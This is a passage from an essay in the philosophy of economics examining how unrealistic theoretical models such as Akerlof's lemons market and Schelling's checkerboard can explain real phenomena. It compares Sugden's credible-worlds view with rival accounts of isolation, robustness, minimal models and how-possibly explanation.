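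Yet neither states a testable hypothesis, and both use assumptions that nobody believes. Akerlof never defines the "lemons principle" that he sees in insurance, credit and employment. Where a market doesn't resemble his model, he says that guarantees, brand names or professional licences have solved the problem, and he treats this as further support for the model. Sugden admits that a follower of Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must risk refutation, would see the hallmarks of pseudo-science here.

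### Readings that Sugden rejects

Perhaps Akerlof and Schelling were studying the models themselves rather than the world. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls work on the internal properties of models *conceptual exploration*. On this reading, Akerlof showed that standard results about markets depend on buyers and sellers being equally well informed, and Schelling gave a counterexample to the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice or official policy.

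Both did achieve this, but Sugden objects that this aim doesn't explain much of what they wrote. Schelling describes players at a baseball training camp who don't mind a mixed table in the cafeteria but feel awkward about joining six players of the other colour. A logical counterexample doesn't need realistic people, so Schelling must have wanted readers to believe that real people have such feelings. Akerlof's pages on insurance and credit would also be unnecessary if he only wanted a counterexample.

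Other philosophers think Schelling offered only a *potential* explanation of segregation. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, accepts that the text supports both readings. But he says Schelling was at least inviting readers to consider that the explanation may be true, not just free of contradiction, and perhaps to investigate whether it is. Sugden is probably right about what Schelling intended, though an author's intentions don't give readers a reason to accept the conclusion.

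*Instrumentalism*, the view of some economists that false assumptions don't matter as long as a theory predicts well, can't justify the checkerboard, because Schelling didn't use it to make definite predictions. Akerlof didn't use his model to make any either. Both also try to persuade readers that their assumptions about people are believable, which would be pointless if only predictions counted. In 2000 Sugden concluded that they were realists, meaning that they took themselves to be describing causes at work in the world. In a 2009 restatement, *Credible Worlds, Capacities and Mechanisms*, he regrets having called their strategies clearly realist and allows that many modellers see their work as conceptual exploration.

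The economist Deirdre McCloskey calls models metaphors and says we should judge them by whether they are apt and illuminating. Sugden doesn't disagree, but he asks in what respect a city is like a checkerboard and how anyone could tell. Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian's comparison with caricature is more specific, because a caricaturist starts from a real face and exaggerates its features. They defend simple models as easier to grasp. Sugden replies that before we can grasp anything, a model must give us a claim about how things are and some reasons to accept it.

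### Why the models are not isolations

A caricature can illuminate its subject because some of its features are real. Mäki develops this idea in his account of isolation, and Hausman gives a similar account. On both accounts, a model describes a few real causes correctly and excludes the rest. Sugden gives the example of a structural engineer who calculates the strength of a new design. The calculation is a good guide to the real structure because the general theory behind it is true.

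For an economic model to work in this way, each assumption must either be a well-founded generalisation about the causes under study or exclude some outside influence, in which case the conclusion needs a matching proviso. Some of Akerlof's assumptions meet this requirement. Most economists think it well founded that people maximise expected utility and that prices settle where markets clear. Akerlof also leaves out guarantees and similar institutions, so his hypothesis can include the proviso "if there are no such institutions".

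Many other assumptions serve neither purpose. Akerlof's model has exactly two types of trader, and its cars differ only in a single number. Schelling's residents live on a square grid and are identical except for their colour. Nobody regards these assumptions as true generalisations, so they would have to become provisos. Schelling's claim would then be that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in just two colours, were content when a third of their neighbours were like them, and followed every other rule of the model, their city would be segregated. As Sugden says, this is "not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem". No observation of Detroit could count against it, because Detroit doesn't meet the conditions.

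Sugden also doubts that the grid isolates anything, since Schelling constructed it himself. He asks what we would have to seal off to make Norwich, where his university is, like a checkerboard.

The theorem argument succeeds against anyone who thinks deduction alone can take us from the model to a conclusion about the city. It is less damaging to Mäki, who allows an economist to defend a false assumption by arguing that it makes no important difference, in which case the conclusion needs no proviso about it. But the economist still has to show that the grid makes no important difference, and can't deduce that from a model that has a grid. So Mäki needs the same kind of further support that Sugden goes on to look for.

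Sugden (2012), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, makes a related reply to people who call simple models "true in the abstract". If they mean that the model's mechanism also operates in the real world, they are only repeating the claim that needed support.

### The gap, and three ways across it

Let x be the thing to be explained, such as the volume of trade, and let v₁ be its suspected cause, such as how much more sellers know than buyers. Let v₂, …, vₙ be everything else that might affect x. In Akerlof's market, v₂ could be the value of a car to a buyer relative to its value to its owner, which he sets at 3/2. A model gives each of these variables a particular value, which Sugden marks with a star. Akerlof proves a statement of this form:

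*If v₂ = v₂\*, …, vₙ = vₙ\*, then x depends on v₁ in a certain way.*

But he wants readers to accept something much more general:

*If v₂, …, vₙ stay fixed at any values, then x depends on v₁ in that way.*

Real markets have other values of v₂, …, vₙ, so the general statement covers them but the one he has proved does not. Sugden suggests three ways in which Akerlof and Schelling might be reasoning from the proved statement to the general one.

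| Schema | Premises | Conclusion, which needs an inductive step |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | F causes R in the model; F operates in the real world; R occurs in the real world | F causes R in the real world |
| Prediction | F causes R in the model; F operates in the real world | R occurs in the real world |
| Abduction | F causes R in the model; R occurs in the real world | F operates in the real world |

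Sugden uses *induction* to mean any reasoning from particular statements to more general ones. In all three schemas, the particular statement is that F causes R in the model. To reach the conclusion, a reader has to believe that F tends to cause R more generally.

Each schema can fail differently. An explanation fails if F and R are both present but something else causes R. For example, a market's goods may be poor because customers can't afford better ones, even if sellers also know more than buyers. A prediction fails if something in the real world counteracts F. Someone who knew only that owners understand their trucks better than buyers do might have predicted that trucks bought used would need more repairs, but Bond found that they didn't. Abduction is the riskiest, because even if F always led to R, R could also have other causes. Sugden later wrote that his "there is reason to believe"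 should have been "there is *some* reason to believe".

*Explanations in search of observations* (Sugden 2011) describes how modellers sometimes start from a credible world they have invented rather than from an observed regularity. They find a regularity in that world and suggest that a similar one may occur somewhere in the real world. If it does, the model offers an explanation of it.

### Do causes add up?

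The gap would close at once if causes worked separately. Suppose that

x = f(v₁) + g(v₂, …, vₙ).

Then changing v₁ from a to b always changes x by f(b) − f(a), whatever the values of the other variables. Forces in Newtonian physics combine by addition, and John Stuart Mill thought that social causes did too, because a society consists of individuals and all its properties derive from theirs. Sugden answers that Mill's reason would show only that we can break social facts down into facts about individuals. It wouldn't follow that if a higher price reduces consumption in one situation, it will also do so in another.

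Hausman defends Mill's assumption by pointing to the success of models that rely on it. Sugden replies that economists may have succeeded because they used such models only where they had separate reasons to expect causes to add up.

Akerlof's own model gives a stronger reason for doubt. In it, hidden information ends all trade if buyers value a car at 1.5 times its quality, but every car can still be sold if they value it at 2.2 times its quality. The effect of hidden information therefore depends on how much buyers value quality, so the effects of these two causes don't simply add.

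### Robustness

A theorist can also change the assumptions and see whether the result still holds. This can justify an assumption that isolates nothing, such as the grid. Sugden ran the checkerboard on a computer with various settings and kept finding segregation, so he expected to find it with settings he hadn't tried. He was almost as confident that it would appear on a board of triangles or hexagons. He calls both inferences inductive too.

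Such inferences call for caution, since they led Sugden to claim mistakenly that even the slightest aversion to being outnumbered would segregate the board. He also thought that Schelling's model gave some reason to believe that the extent of segregation in real cities doesn't vary with the strength of people's preferences, although it did vary on Schelling's own boards. Anyone can catch a mistake about checkerboards by rerunning the program, but similar mistakes about cities are much harder to catch.

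Sugden attributes to Akerlof the generalisation that in all markets, other things being equal, trade falls as information becomes more unequal. The complete collapse of trade in Akerlof's model is fragile. It does not happen if all his numbers stay the same but 20 of every 100 owners know no more about their cars than buyers do. At a price of 1, these 20 are willing to sell, because the average car is worth 1 to them. Of the other 80 owners, only the 40 whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell. The cars on offer are then 20 with an average quality of 1 and 40 with an average of 0.5, which gives an overall average of 2/3. A car is therefore worth 3/2 × 2/3 = 1 to a buyer, and all 60 can sell.

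This example still fits the generalisation, because trade rises when fewer owners have private knowledge. But *Information and the Market for Lemons* (Levin, 2001) shows that greater inequality of information doesn't always reduce the gains from trade. When sellers learn more, buyers become warier and demand falls, but sellers may also become willing to sell things they would otherwise have kept.

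Trade can increase when information becomes less equal. Suppose half the cars are good, and a good car is worth $10,000 to its owner but only $8,000 to a buyer. The rest are bad, and a bad car is worth $2,000 to its owner but $3,000 to a buyer who enjoys repairs. If nobody can tell which cars are good, owners want at least $6,000, the average value to them. Buyers will pay only $5,500, so nobody trades. If only the owners find out which cars are bad, they can sell those for between $2,000 and $3,000. Buyers will pay that because they know that only a bad car would be on sale at that price, so half the cars are sold.

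Akerlof excluded this case by assuming that every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. Kessler (2001), in *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, also studied used cars and found that a market may do better or worse as more sellers lack information, depending partly on the size of the gains from trade.

So the broad generalisation is false, but a narrower one is true. If every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner, and buyers can afford the cars, owners can sell all of them when nobody knows their quality. Giving owners private knowledge of quality can't increase trade, and may reduce it. Testing for robustness was useful because it identified a condition economists need to check before applying Akerlof's result to a real market.

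Sugden argues that robustness can't be enough, because it only compares models with other models, not with the real world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that robustness can still change what we should believe about the world. They distinguish the assumptions that describe the main cause from those that only make the model workable. If real people do mind being outnumbered, and segregation appears on many boards that are unrealistic in different ways, then the result is more likely to come from the preferences and less likely to come from some peculiarity of squares. That seems right, and it is close to Sugden's view, since Kuorikoski and Lehtinen agree with him that robustness is useless if all the assumptions are unrealistic.

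The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright is more pessimistic. In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* (2009), she argues that economists have few general principles, so they need many unrealistic assumptions about structure to get interesting results. Since the results plainly depend on these assumptions, an inductive leap to a real situation "seems a bad bet".

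Her case against Schelling included a study in which people always preferred more integration and the outcome depended on the shape of the space. Sugden replied in 2009 that the study replaces the preference Schelling was examining. He is right about that example, but a later comparison by Boke and colleagues supports her general point better. Some of their rules for searching and moving never produced segregation, even though the agents still wanted a certain share of neighbours like themselves.

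### Worlds that could be real

Sugden uses *credibility* to mean how easily we can understand a model as a description of how the world could be. He proposes that the more credible a model is, the more confidence we can have in an inference from it.

Sugden starts from ordinary inferences between real places. If we find segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Detroit, we will expect to find it in Cleveland. We may not know what causes it, but we assume that similar forces act in all large industrial cities in that part of the United States. Sugden calls the cities already observed natural models of those forces. He asks why, if we can learn about Cleveland from Baltimore, we can't also learn about it from a city that Schelling invented.

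Sugden explains what makes an invented city suitable by comparing models with realistic novels. The characters in a novel never lived, but readers should feel that people like them could have, and that events follow naturally from how the characters think and how the world works. He remembers reading Stan Barstow's *A Kind of Loving* as a teenager. In it, an ordinary young man gets his girlfriend pregnant and has to marry her. The book gave Sugden a vivid sense of what might follow from things he could imagine doing himself.

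He offers two tests of credibility, both concerning coherence. One is that a model's assumptions should fit naturally together, which requires more than logical consistency. If agents calculate brilliantly in one part of a model and follow crude rules of thumb in another, readers may suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result. A novel has the same fault when someone in it acts out of character.

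The assumptions should also fit what we know about causes in the real world. Akerlof's assumption that prices move towards market-clearing levels has support from many natural and laboratory markets. But a model doesn't have to match any particular place. A novelist could not call a middle-aged Englishman Duck Bill Platypus, but she can call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, even though most middle-aged Englishmen are not called Frank. In the same way, Sugden doesn't object to Akerlof making every car worth exactly 50% more to buyers than to owners.

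These tests exclude some models that are logically sound. In 2022 Itzhak Gilboa and three other theorists described how economists sometimes look for any assumptions that would make an awkward fact consistent with standard theory. In one such model, people care about being richer than others because the children of the rich will marry the most desirable spouses. Gilboa's group thought this kind of work was "akin to" building credible worlds. Sugden disagreed, arguing that theorists who don't mind whether an explanation is plausible aren't trying to make it credible. He accused some theorists of bad faith for presenting a model as an explanation and then calling it merely an exercise when well-informed listeners object.

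Schelling's checkerboard is an awkward example for Sugden, since it looks nothing like a city. He admits that Schelling seems less concerned than Akerlof with making his world believable, and mostly writes about dimes and pennies. But he notes that Schelling sometimes calls a coin "he", and thinks readers should imagine people with understandable feelings. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen point out that people in real cities often live above one another, and that the checkerboard would have convinced nobody if readers had thought such differences mattered. They conclude that Sugden's judgements of similarity depend on robustness, because we have to know which differences are harmless before we can say that a model resembles a city in the ways that matter.

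### Credible or merely familiar?

A story can be coherent and still describe something impossible. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, mentions an early twentieth-century science-fiction story about a generator that disturbs the ether. A reader who didn't know that physicists had abandoned the ether would have had no reason to find the story incredible. If models are credible in the same sense as novels, a credible model may also describe something that couldn't happen.

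Sugden's requirement that a model fit what we know about real causes is a partial answer, but Sjölin Wirling asks what knowledge this includes. The laws of nature don't help much, since nobody doubted that a city of tolerant people could become segregated without breaking the laws of physics. Economics and sociology have few laws of their own, and those have exceptions. Theorists also build simple models like this for subjects that have no established theory yet. So readers have to rely on a general sense of how people behave, which may be wrong.

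Judgments of credibility have been wrong before. In 1970 most economists would have found it credible for a model to assume that people choose and price bets by expected utility. Students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments then put a higher price on one bet but chose the other.

As a behavioural economist, Sugden took part in a similar controversy. Surveys had found a large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Orthodox theorists suggested that respondents had misreported their preferences, or that the gap was an ordinary effect of income. Experimenters introduced real incentives and controlled for income, and the gap remained. Economists had to give up an assumption that had seemed as basic as any other, that preferences don't depend on what people already have.

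The philosopher Julian Reiss objects that a person's education, values and favourite theories affect what they find credible, but have no essential connection with whether a model explains anything. Sugden accepts that these things affect credibility. He imagines one economist who thinks people usually choose rationally and another who thinks they often rely on mental shortcuts. The first will find a model with rational agents more like the real world than the second will, and will be more impressed if it reproduces a real pattern. Sugden concludes that whether something is explanatory is "ultimately a psychological notion".

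Sugden also says that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to count as explanatory. It is one important way of judging how similar the model is to the world, and similarity is the more basic idea. He says there is no need to ask for a further reason why the model really explains.

But if the two economists disagree about a housing policy, they will need some way to find out whose judgement is better. Sugden suggests asking how successful a community of researchers has been at discovering regularities that were unexpected but turned out to be predictable. This is a good standard because researchers can fail to meet it however credible they find their own models. It also means that credibility is a reason to take a model seriously only until someone has checked it against evidence.

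### Is an invented city a sample of anything?

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen doubt that the step from model to world resembles an inference from one population to another. In their view, working with a model is arguing from assumptions to conclusions with the help of equations or a computer. A model contains no information beyond what is already in its assumptions, so studying it is not like making an observation.

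The comparison between Baltimore and the checkerboard supports them. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's. Perhaps it isn't, but Baltimore also has landlords, banks and a history of discrimination. The causes of Baltimore's segregation are present there whether or not anyone has identified them, and they may also be present in Cleveland. Roush calls this advantage black-boxing. The checkerboard contains only the causes that Schelling gave it, so we can learn about Cleveland from it only if those causes operate there too.

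Sugden compares the checkerboard with the fruit flies that biologists use to study evolution. Like the checkerboard, flies are not simplified versions of what they are used to understand, and biologists rely on the claim that flies and humans share certain mechanisms. But nobody designed the fly's mechanisms, and biologists can discover ones they never suspected.

Selection is also a problem. A researcher who collects data on Baltimore doesn't choose how segregated it is, whereas Schelling tried out arrangements until he found patterns that interested him. Sugden replied in 2012 that it is hard to make a simple model reproduce a real pattern while respecting the usual constraints on modelling. When someone succeeds, the surprise gives us some reason to think that the match isn't an accident. The strength of that reason depends on how many other mechanisms would produce the same pattern and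 on how many models people tried before one worked, though journals and textbooks seldom record the failures.

Sugden could answer that every induction depends on judgements of similarity that nobody can prove. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word *grue*, which applies to things first examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the observations alone which colour to expect after that date. Sugden is inclined to agree with David Hume that induction rests on associations the mind finds natural, which psychology may explain but can't justify. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* uses game theory's analysis of conventions to examine in what sense such inferences can be valid. Still, sharing this problem doesn't make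 all inductions equally good. We have seen many real cities resemble one another, and have much less experience of cities resembling boards.

Someone can nevertheless learn from the checkerboard without treating it as a sample. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a city's residents have mild or strong preferences about their neighbours. She believes that strong preferences would produce segregation 80% of the time and mild ones only 20% of the time. When she learns that the city is segregated, the probability she should give to mild preferences is

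(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

Then she works through Schelling's model and decides that mild preferences would also produce segregation 80% of the time. The same calculation now gives 50%. She has good reason to change her mind about a real city without observing anything new there. But she has only returned to the probability she started with, before she knew the city was segregated. She no longer has a reason to blame strong preferences, but she also has no reason to think mild ones are more likely than strong ones.

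## Rival accounts of what theoretical models are for

Schelling's checkerboard model shows that mild preferences could divide a city. Sugden thinks a model can also give us some reason to believe that they actually do, if the world it describes is credible enough. His rivals rarely dispute the model's results, but they disagree about what we can conclude from them about a real city such as Detroit, and about what else we have to know first.

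### Causes that work the same way elsewhere

Nancy Cartwright thinks a model is for finding out what one cause does by itself. This is useful only if the cause has a stable *capacity*, a power to contribute the same influence in many settings, even where other influences hide it. Gravity has one, since it pulls on a feather in a gale just as it does in a vacuum.

Sugden hoped to avoid isolation by treating an invented city as one more city. In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, Cartwright replies that models of parallel worlds generally still serve to isolate a cause. Suppose the wish for neighbours of one's own colour has no stable tendency, and works one way in Baltimore and another in Cleveland. Then nobody can learn how it will work in Cleveland from watching it on a board, however believable the board is.

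She objects that economists' results plainly depend on unrealistic assumptions. Her objection relies on the undisputed rule that one should not extend a conclusion from a special case to situations known to differ in relevant respects.

Akerlof's market shows how hard it is to establish a capacity. Hidden information usually reduces trade there, but it can increase trade if buyers of bad cars enjoy repairs. A defender of capacities could say that hidden information makes buyers more cautious and owners of bad cars more willing to sell, and that the direction of each effect never changes. That may well be right, but an economist would still need to know how strong each effect is before predicting anything about an actual market.

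On Cartwright's view, we can use Schelling's checkerboard model to learn about segregation in Detroit only if the wish not to be outnumbered pushes people apart wherever it occurs. The evidence for this has to come from real cities. Card, Mas and Rothstein found that neighbourhoods tipped at higher minority shares in cities with more tolerant white residents, but this is modest evidence because those cities also differed in many other ways.

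### A model as an argument

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen ask how anyone could learn something new about real cities by examining an imaginary one. We find out about the world through causal contact with it, and nobody has causal contact with an imaginary city. They answer that all the contact took place earlier, when somebody observed people and formed the model's assumptions. The model only helps us see what follows from those assumptions.

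Kuorikoski and Lehtinen compare this with long multiplication, an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Few people can multiply 347 by 286 in their heads, but with pen and paper they need only multiply and add single digits to get 99,242. The answer is new to them, even though it follows from the two numbers. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think that moving coins around a board is also reasoning with an external aid, even though it feels more like experimenting.

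Some defend robustness as a test of reasoning from models with false assumptions. A modeller can replace one false assumption with another that is equally unrealistic, for example by using a board of hexagons instead of squares, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

The philosopher Margherita Harris criticised this defence of robustness in 2021. In 2010 Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni had required the different derivations to be independent, meaning that learning that a result follows from the core assumptions and one false extra assumption should not change our expectation that it also follows from the core and a different extra assumption. Harris objects that our expectation will change because both derivations share the same core, so they are not independent.

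A 2025 objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober goes deeper. A proof that a result follows from certain assumptions is a necessary truth, and standard probability theory gives every necessary truth T a probability of 1. For any hypothesis H,

P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H).

Learning T therefore can't change the probability of anything, and a tenth derivation of segregation should leave us exactly where we were.

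Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (forthcoming in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*), answers that this applies only to someone who already knows every consequence of every assumption. Real modellers don't, so he proposes two rules for them. They should become more confident that a result depends on an assumption X when they derive it from a new set of assumptions that includes X, and less confident when they derive it without X.

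His example comes from ecology. During the First World War, predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic, at a time when there was less fishing. Vito Volterra explained this with a model of prey, x, and predators, y:

dx/dt = αx − βxy  
dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Here α is the growth rate of the prey when nothing eats them, γ is the death rate of predators without food, and β and δ measure how much predators harm the prey and benefit from them. The populations rise and fall around the levels at which both equations equal zero, x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Fishing that removes both kinds at rate k changes these levels to

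x = (γ + k)/δ and y = (α − k)/β.

With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there are on average 50 prey and 10 predators without fishing. With fishing at k = 0.2, the averages are 70 prey and 8 predators. Since fishing reduces the average number of predators, a war that stops fishing increases it.

Volterra assumed that prey have nowhere to hide. Later modellers gave them cover and got the same result. By Lehtinen's rules, they should stop suspecting that the result depends on the lack of cover and become more confident that it depends on what the models share, which is that predators gain from prey and prey lose from predators. Lehtinen needs both rules because someone could add "the moon is made of green cheese" to Volterra's assumptions and still derive the same result. The first rule alone would then suggest that the result depends on the added assumption, but the second prevents this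 because the result also follows without it.

Lehtinen concedes that such reasoning establishes only the link between assumptions and result, since it adds no new observations. But if the core assumptions also lead to another result that has been observed, that observation supports the core. Robustness shows that the new result does not depend on the false extra assumptions, so the support for the core extends indirectly to the new result. This is a better defence than the broader claim that robust results deserve belief.

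In *Segregation That No One Seeks* (2012), Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg simulated a checkerboard whose agents wanted to belong to the smallest possible minority. Even these agents ended up segregated when they knew about their wider communities as well as their immediate neighbours. Because segregation arose without the wish that Schelling thought responsible, by Lehtinen's second rule the result should make us less confident that segregation depends on that wish, though it could also be taken as evidence of robustness. If segregation can arise from such different wishes, a segregated city is weaker evidence of what its residents want.

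### What a single possibility can overturn

Daniel Hausman treats a model as the definition of a kind of system, and a definition is neither true nor false. Schelling's rules, for example, define a checkerboard city. To make a claim about the world, an economist must add that some real place is such a city, and that claim needs its own evidence. Economists doing conceptual exploration make no such claim, so they need only correct proofs. Their work produces better concepts for theories that may later explain something.

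On this view, Schelling's checkerboard model shows only that a segregated city need not have strongly prejudiced residents. Sugden thinks Schelling was trying to show more, but this is the only conclusion that every author discussed here would accept.

In 2009 Till Grüne-Yanoff argued that we can learn about the world even from a *minimal model*, which he defined as one that isolates no real factor and lacks "any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world". Learning here means a justified change in how confident we are in a hypothesis. He had in mind hypotheses that something is impossible or necessary, such as "segregation requires strong prejudice". A single credible possibility of segregation without strong prejudice counts against that hypothesis.

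Biology has a well-known case of the same kind. Many animals settle disputes by threats and displays instead of fighting to the death, and some biologists thought that such restraint must have evolved because it benefits the group. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price described a model in which it need not. In its simplest version, two animals contest something worth V. "Hawks" fight until one of them suffers an injury costing C, which is more than V. "Doves" only display, and retreat if attacked. Two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, a hawk takes the whole of V from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each on average. If h is the share of hawks, both types do equally well when

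h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2,

which gives h = V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, hawks make up only a fifth of the population. Most contestants hold back, though each strategy spreads only by serving the animals that use it.

If the animals can tell which of them was there first, one stable rule is that owners fight and intruders give way. The reverse rule, under which owners give up their territory to every intruder, is just as stable, because an owner who broke it would meet an intruder ready to fight and would get −4 on average instead of 0. Sugden notes that Maynard Smith later learned of a few apparent cases of owners behaving in this paradoxical way in nature, and took their rarity as support for the view that the behaviour is possible but unlikely. He needed observations of real animals to judge how likely it was, because he could derive only its possibility from the model.

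Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, uses the checkerboard and the hawks and doves to argue that Grüne-Yanoff's thesis is either unfounded or trivial. He considers it unfounded if a minimal model has nothing in common with the world, since it is then a mystery why the model's results should change our minds about the world. The thesis is trivial if "minimal" means only that nobody has yet worked out what the model and the world have in common, because they may have a great deal in common and we can obviously learn from such a model. Fumagalli adds that one can nearly always find some similarity between a model and a target, so there may not be any minimal models in the strict sense. *No Learning from Minimal Models*, an earlier version of the argument, concludes that we can learn about real targets from such models only if we add further information or presuppositions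 about those targets.

Fumagalli seems right about the strict definition. Readers of Schelling change their minds about cities because they already know that people notice their neighbours' race and sometimes move house. If the coins had stood for nothing familiar, readers would have learned only about coins from the same patterns. But this weakens Grüne-Yanoff's position less than it seems to, since he says that a model must be credible before it can count against a belief, and readers use their knowledge of people to judge whether it is.

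More recently the argument has moved to what "possible" means. In 2022 Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff distinguished *epistemic* possibility, which depends on what we know, from *objective* possibility, which depends on how things are. Someone who hasn't tried to factorise 8,051 can say that for all he knows it is prime, but it couldn't have been, because it is 83 times 97. They argue that much of the dispute about minimal models comes from confusing the two kinds of possibility.

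Fumagalli replies in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* that the distinction doesn't help, because a model that resembles nothing still can't, by itself, justify a claim about what is objectively possible for a real city. He recommends giving up the strictest definitions of "minimal". In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling (2022) defends a view that Fumagalli could mostly accept. Just as we know that a cup can break because we have seen similar cups break, we can learn what is possible for a target from what actually happens in a model that is similar to it in the relevant respects. So even the modest conclusion that mild preferences *could* divide Detroit requires some likeness between Detroit and the board.

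### Cases and templates

In 2014 Itzhak Gilboa and three colleagues proposed that economists often reason from cases instead of general rules, as a doctor may treat a patient by recalling similar patients without knowing any rule that covers them all. On their account, a model is a *theoretical case*, which economists can compare with the problem at hand just as they compare historical episodes and experiments. The similarity between the case and the problem is what justifies a conclusion.

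Suppose a planner wants to know whether a mixed suburb will stay mixed. She thinks of a nearby suburb that became segregated and gives it a similarity of 0.5. Another stayed mixed, and she gives it 0.6. She also remembers the checkerboard and gives it 0.2. The checkerboard raises the total for segregation from 0.5 to 0.7, which is above the 0.6 for staying mixed.

This describes how many economists talk, and it explains why they can find a model useful without believing any general law based on it. As an account of justification, it has a serious gap. Gilboa's group put models on an equal footing with data, but the planner can design new boards herself and has no such control over what happened in the suburbs. If she requires only a fifth of a coin's neighbours to be like it, the board stays mixed in most versions of Schelling's game, and she can count that result as a case for the opposite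 conclusion.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova gives models a smaller role. In a 2008 paper she treats a model as a template for causal claims of the form "in situations with features \_\_\_, F causes B". The model supplies F and B, but not the features of the real situations in which the claim holds. Economists have to find those by experiment, and the experiment, not the model, justifies the claim.

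Her main example is the sale of radio licences that the US government began in 1994. Auction theorists had proved, for instance, that open bidding can encourage higher bids, because bidders learn from one another what an item is worth. But they had proved this for much simpler auctions. The government was selling many licences at once, and the value of one to a telephone company depended on which others it could get. No model covered the whole situation, so the designers took ideas from several. Experimenters, including Charles Plott, tested proposed rules on people in a laboratory. They gathered evidence about how a package of rules worked together, which no theorem had covered.

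The auction is a poor guide to most of economics because the government could write its rules to match those that had worked in the laboratory. Experimenters usually have to argue that the world resembles their laboratory. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation lacks the auction's advantage, since nobody can rebuild a city like Detroit to match the model. On Alexandrova's account, Schelling gave us the template "in cities with features \_\_\_, the wish not to be heavily outnumbered causes segregation", and researchers still have to find out which features belong in the blank.

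### Three statements that cannot all be true

Julian Reiss put the underlying problem as a paradox in 2012. Each of these statements is plausible, but any two of them rule out the third:

1. Economic models are false.
2. Economic models nevertheless explain.
3. Only true accounts explain.

Schelling's model represents a city as a grid of squares, which Detroit is not. Many readers still feel that the model explains something about Detroit, yet a false story about why a city is segregated surely doesn't explain its segregation. Several of the accounts below predate Reiss's discussion of this puzzle, so the table gives what they imply about it.

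| Author | Gives up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mäki | 1 | A model with false assumptions can be true about the mechanism it isolates |
| Kuorikoski and Lehtinen | 1 | The conclusion can be true if it depends only on the true assumptions |
| Cartwright | 1 for a model that reveals a capacity, otherwise 2 | Many economic models fail to isolate a cause in the right way |
| Hausman | 2 | A definition explains nothing until someone applies it to a real system |
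| Grüne-Yanoff | 2, for minimal models | They show only how something could happen |
| Gilboa's group | 2 | A model is a case for comparison, and people do the explaining |
| Alexandrova | 2 | Tested causal claims explain, and models only suggest them |
| Sugden | 3 | A fictional account can explain if it is similar enough to the world |

Sugden's answer makes the largest concession. He holds that models are false and that they still explain, and to keep both claims he makes explanation partly a matter of what people find convincing. But people have found false explanations convincing too, and we want to be able to say that those explanations failed.

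The case for giving up the first statement depends on what "false" applies to. Lehtinen describes Mäki's lifelong project as separating realism, a view about what science aims at, from the realisticness of particular assumptions. An economist can aim at the truth while using a false assumption, if the assumption serves the right function. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015) develop a similar answer in *External representations and scientific understanding*. They think that to explain something is to know what would have happened if things had been different. In Akerlof's model, all the cars could have been sold if owners had known no more than buyers. For the model to explain a real market, that claim must be true of the market, but the assumption that quality runs evenly from 0 to 2 need not be.

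This seems to be the best solution, but it has to be applied one case at a time. Whether Schelling's model explains Detroit's segregation depends on whether Detroit would have been less segregated if its residents hadn't minded being outnumbered. Until someone has evidence that it would have been, those who give up the second statement are right about Detroit.

### From how possibly to how actually

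The philosopher William Dray introduced the phrase "how-possibly explanation" in 1957 for accounts of how something could have happened when people had thought it impossible. Philosophers now also use it for any account that identifies possible causes. A how-actually explanation identifies the actual causes. The same model can give either, depending on what else its user knows.

Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013), points out that a model may refer to merely possible processes, background conditions and results. This suggests looking for evidence of each. By this standard, Akerlof's explanation is fairly well supported in insurance, though not in the used-car market he is famous for. Hendren's study of people whom insurers turn away has evidence of all three: the missing insurance is the result, the customers' private knowledge is the background condition, and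 his calculation that this knowledge could keep insurers away is evidence for the process. Bond looked for the result in the market for used pickup trucks and couldn't find it.

In Schelling's case the result is beyond doubt, so everything turns on the conditions and the process. Recall the reader who thought mild and strong preferences equally likely, and who learned from the checkerboard that a segregated city gave her no reason to favour either. Suppose she now sees a survey in which most residents say they would be happy as a minority. If she thinks such answers have a 70% chance of appearing where preferences are mild and a 10% chance where they are strong, the probability of mild preferences becomes

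(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%.

The survey provides evidence about the residents that the model couldn't, because the survey's results depended on what the residents were like. But it is evidence only that their preferences are mild, and banks and landlords might have divided the city anyway.

To identify the process behind segregation, researchers need evidence that it would produce and rival processes would not. *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) uses a difference between Schelling's two models. In his tipping model, people care only about the racial mix of their own neighbourhood. In his checkerboard model, each person has a different set of neighbours, so a change in one place affects people just beyond it. The models therefore have different implications for two neighbourhoods where a tenth of the residents belong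 to a minority, if one borders a large minority area and the other lies deep inside a white one. If people look only at their own neighbourhood, the two should have similar futures, but if they also look across the boundary, the first should change sooner.

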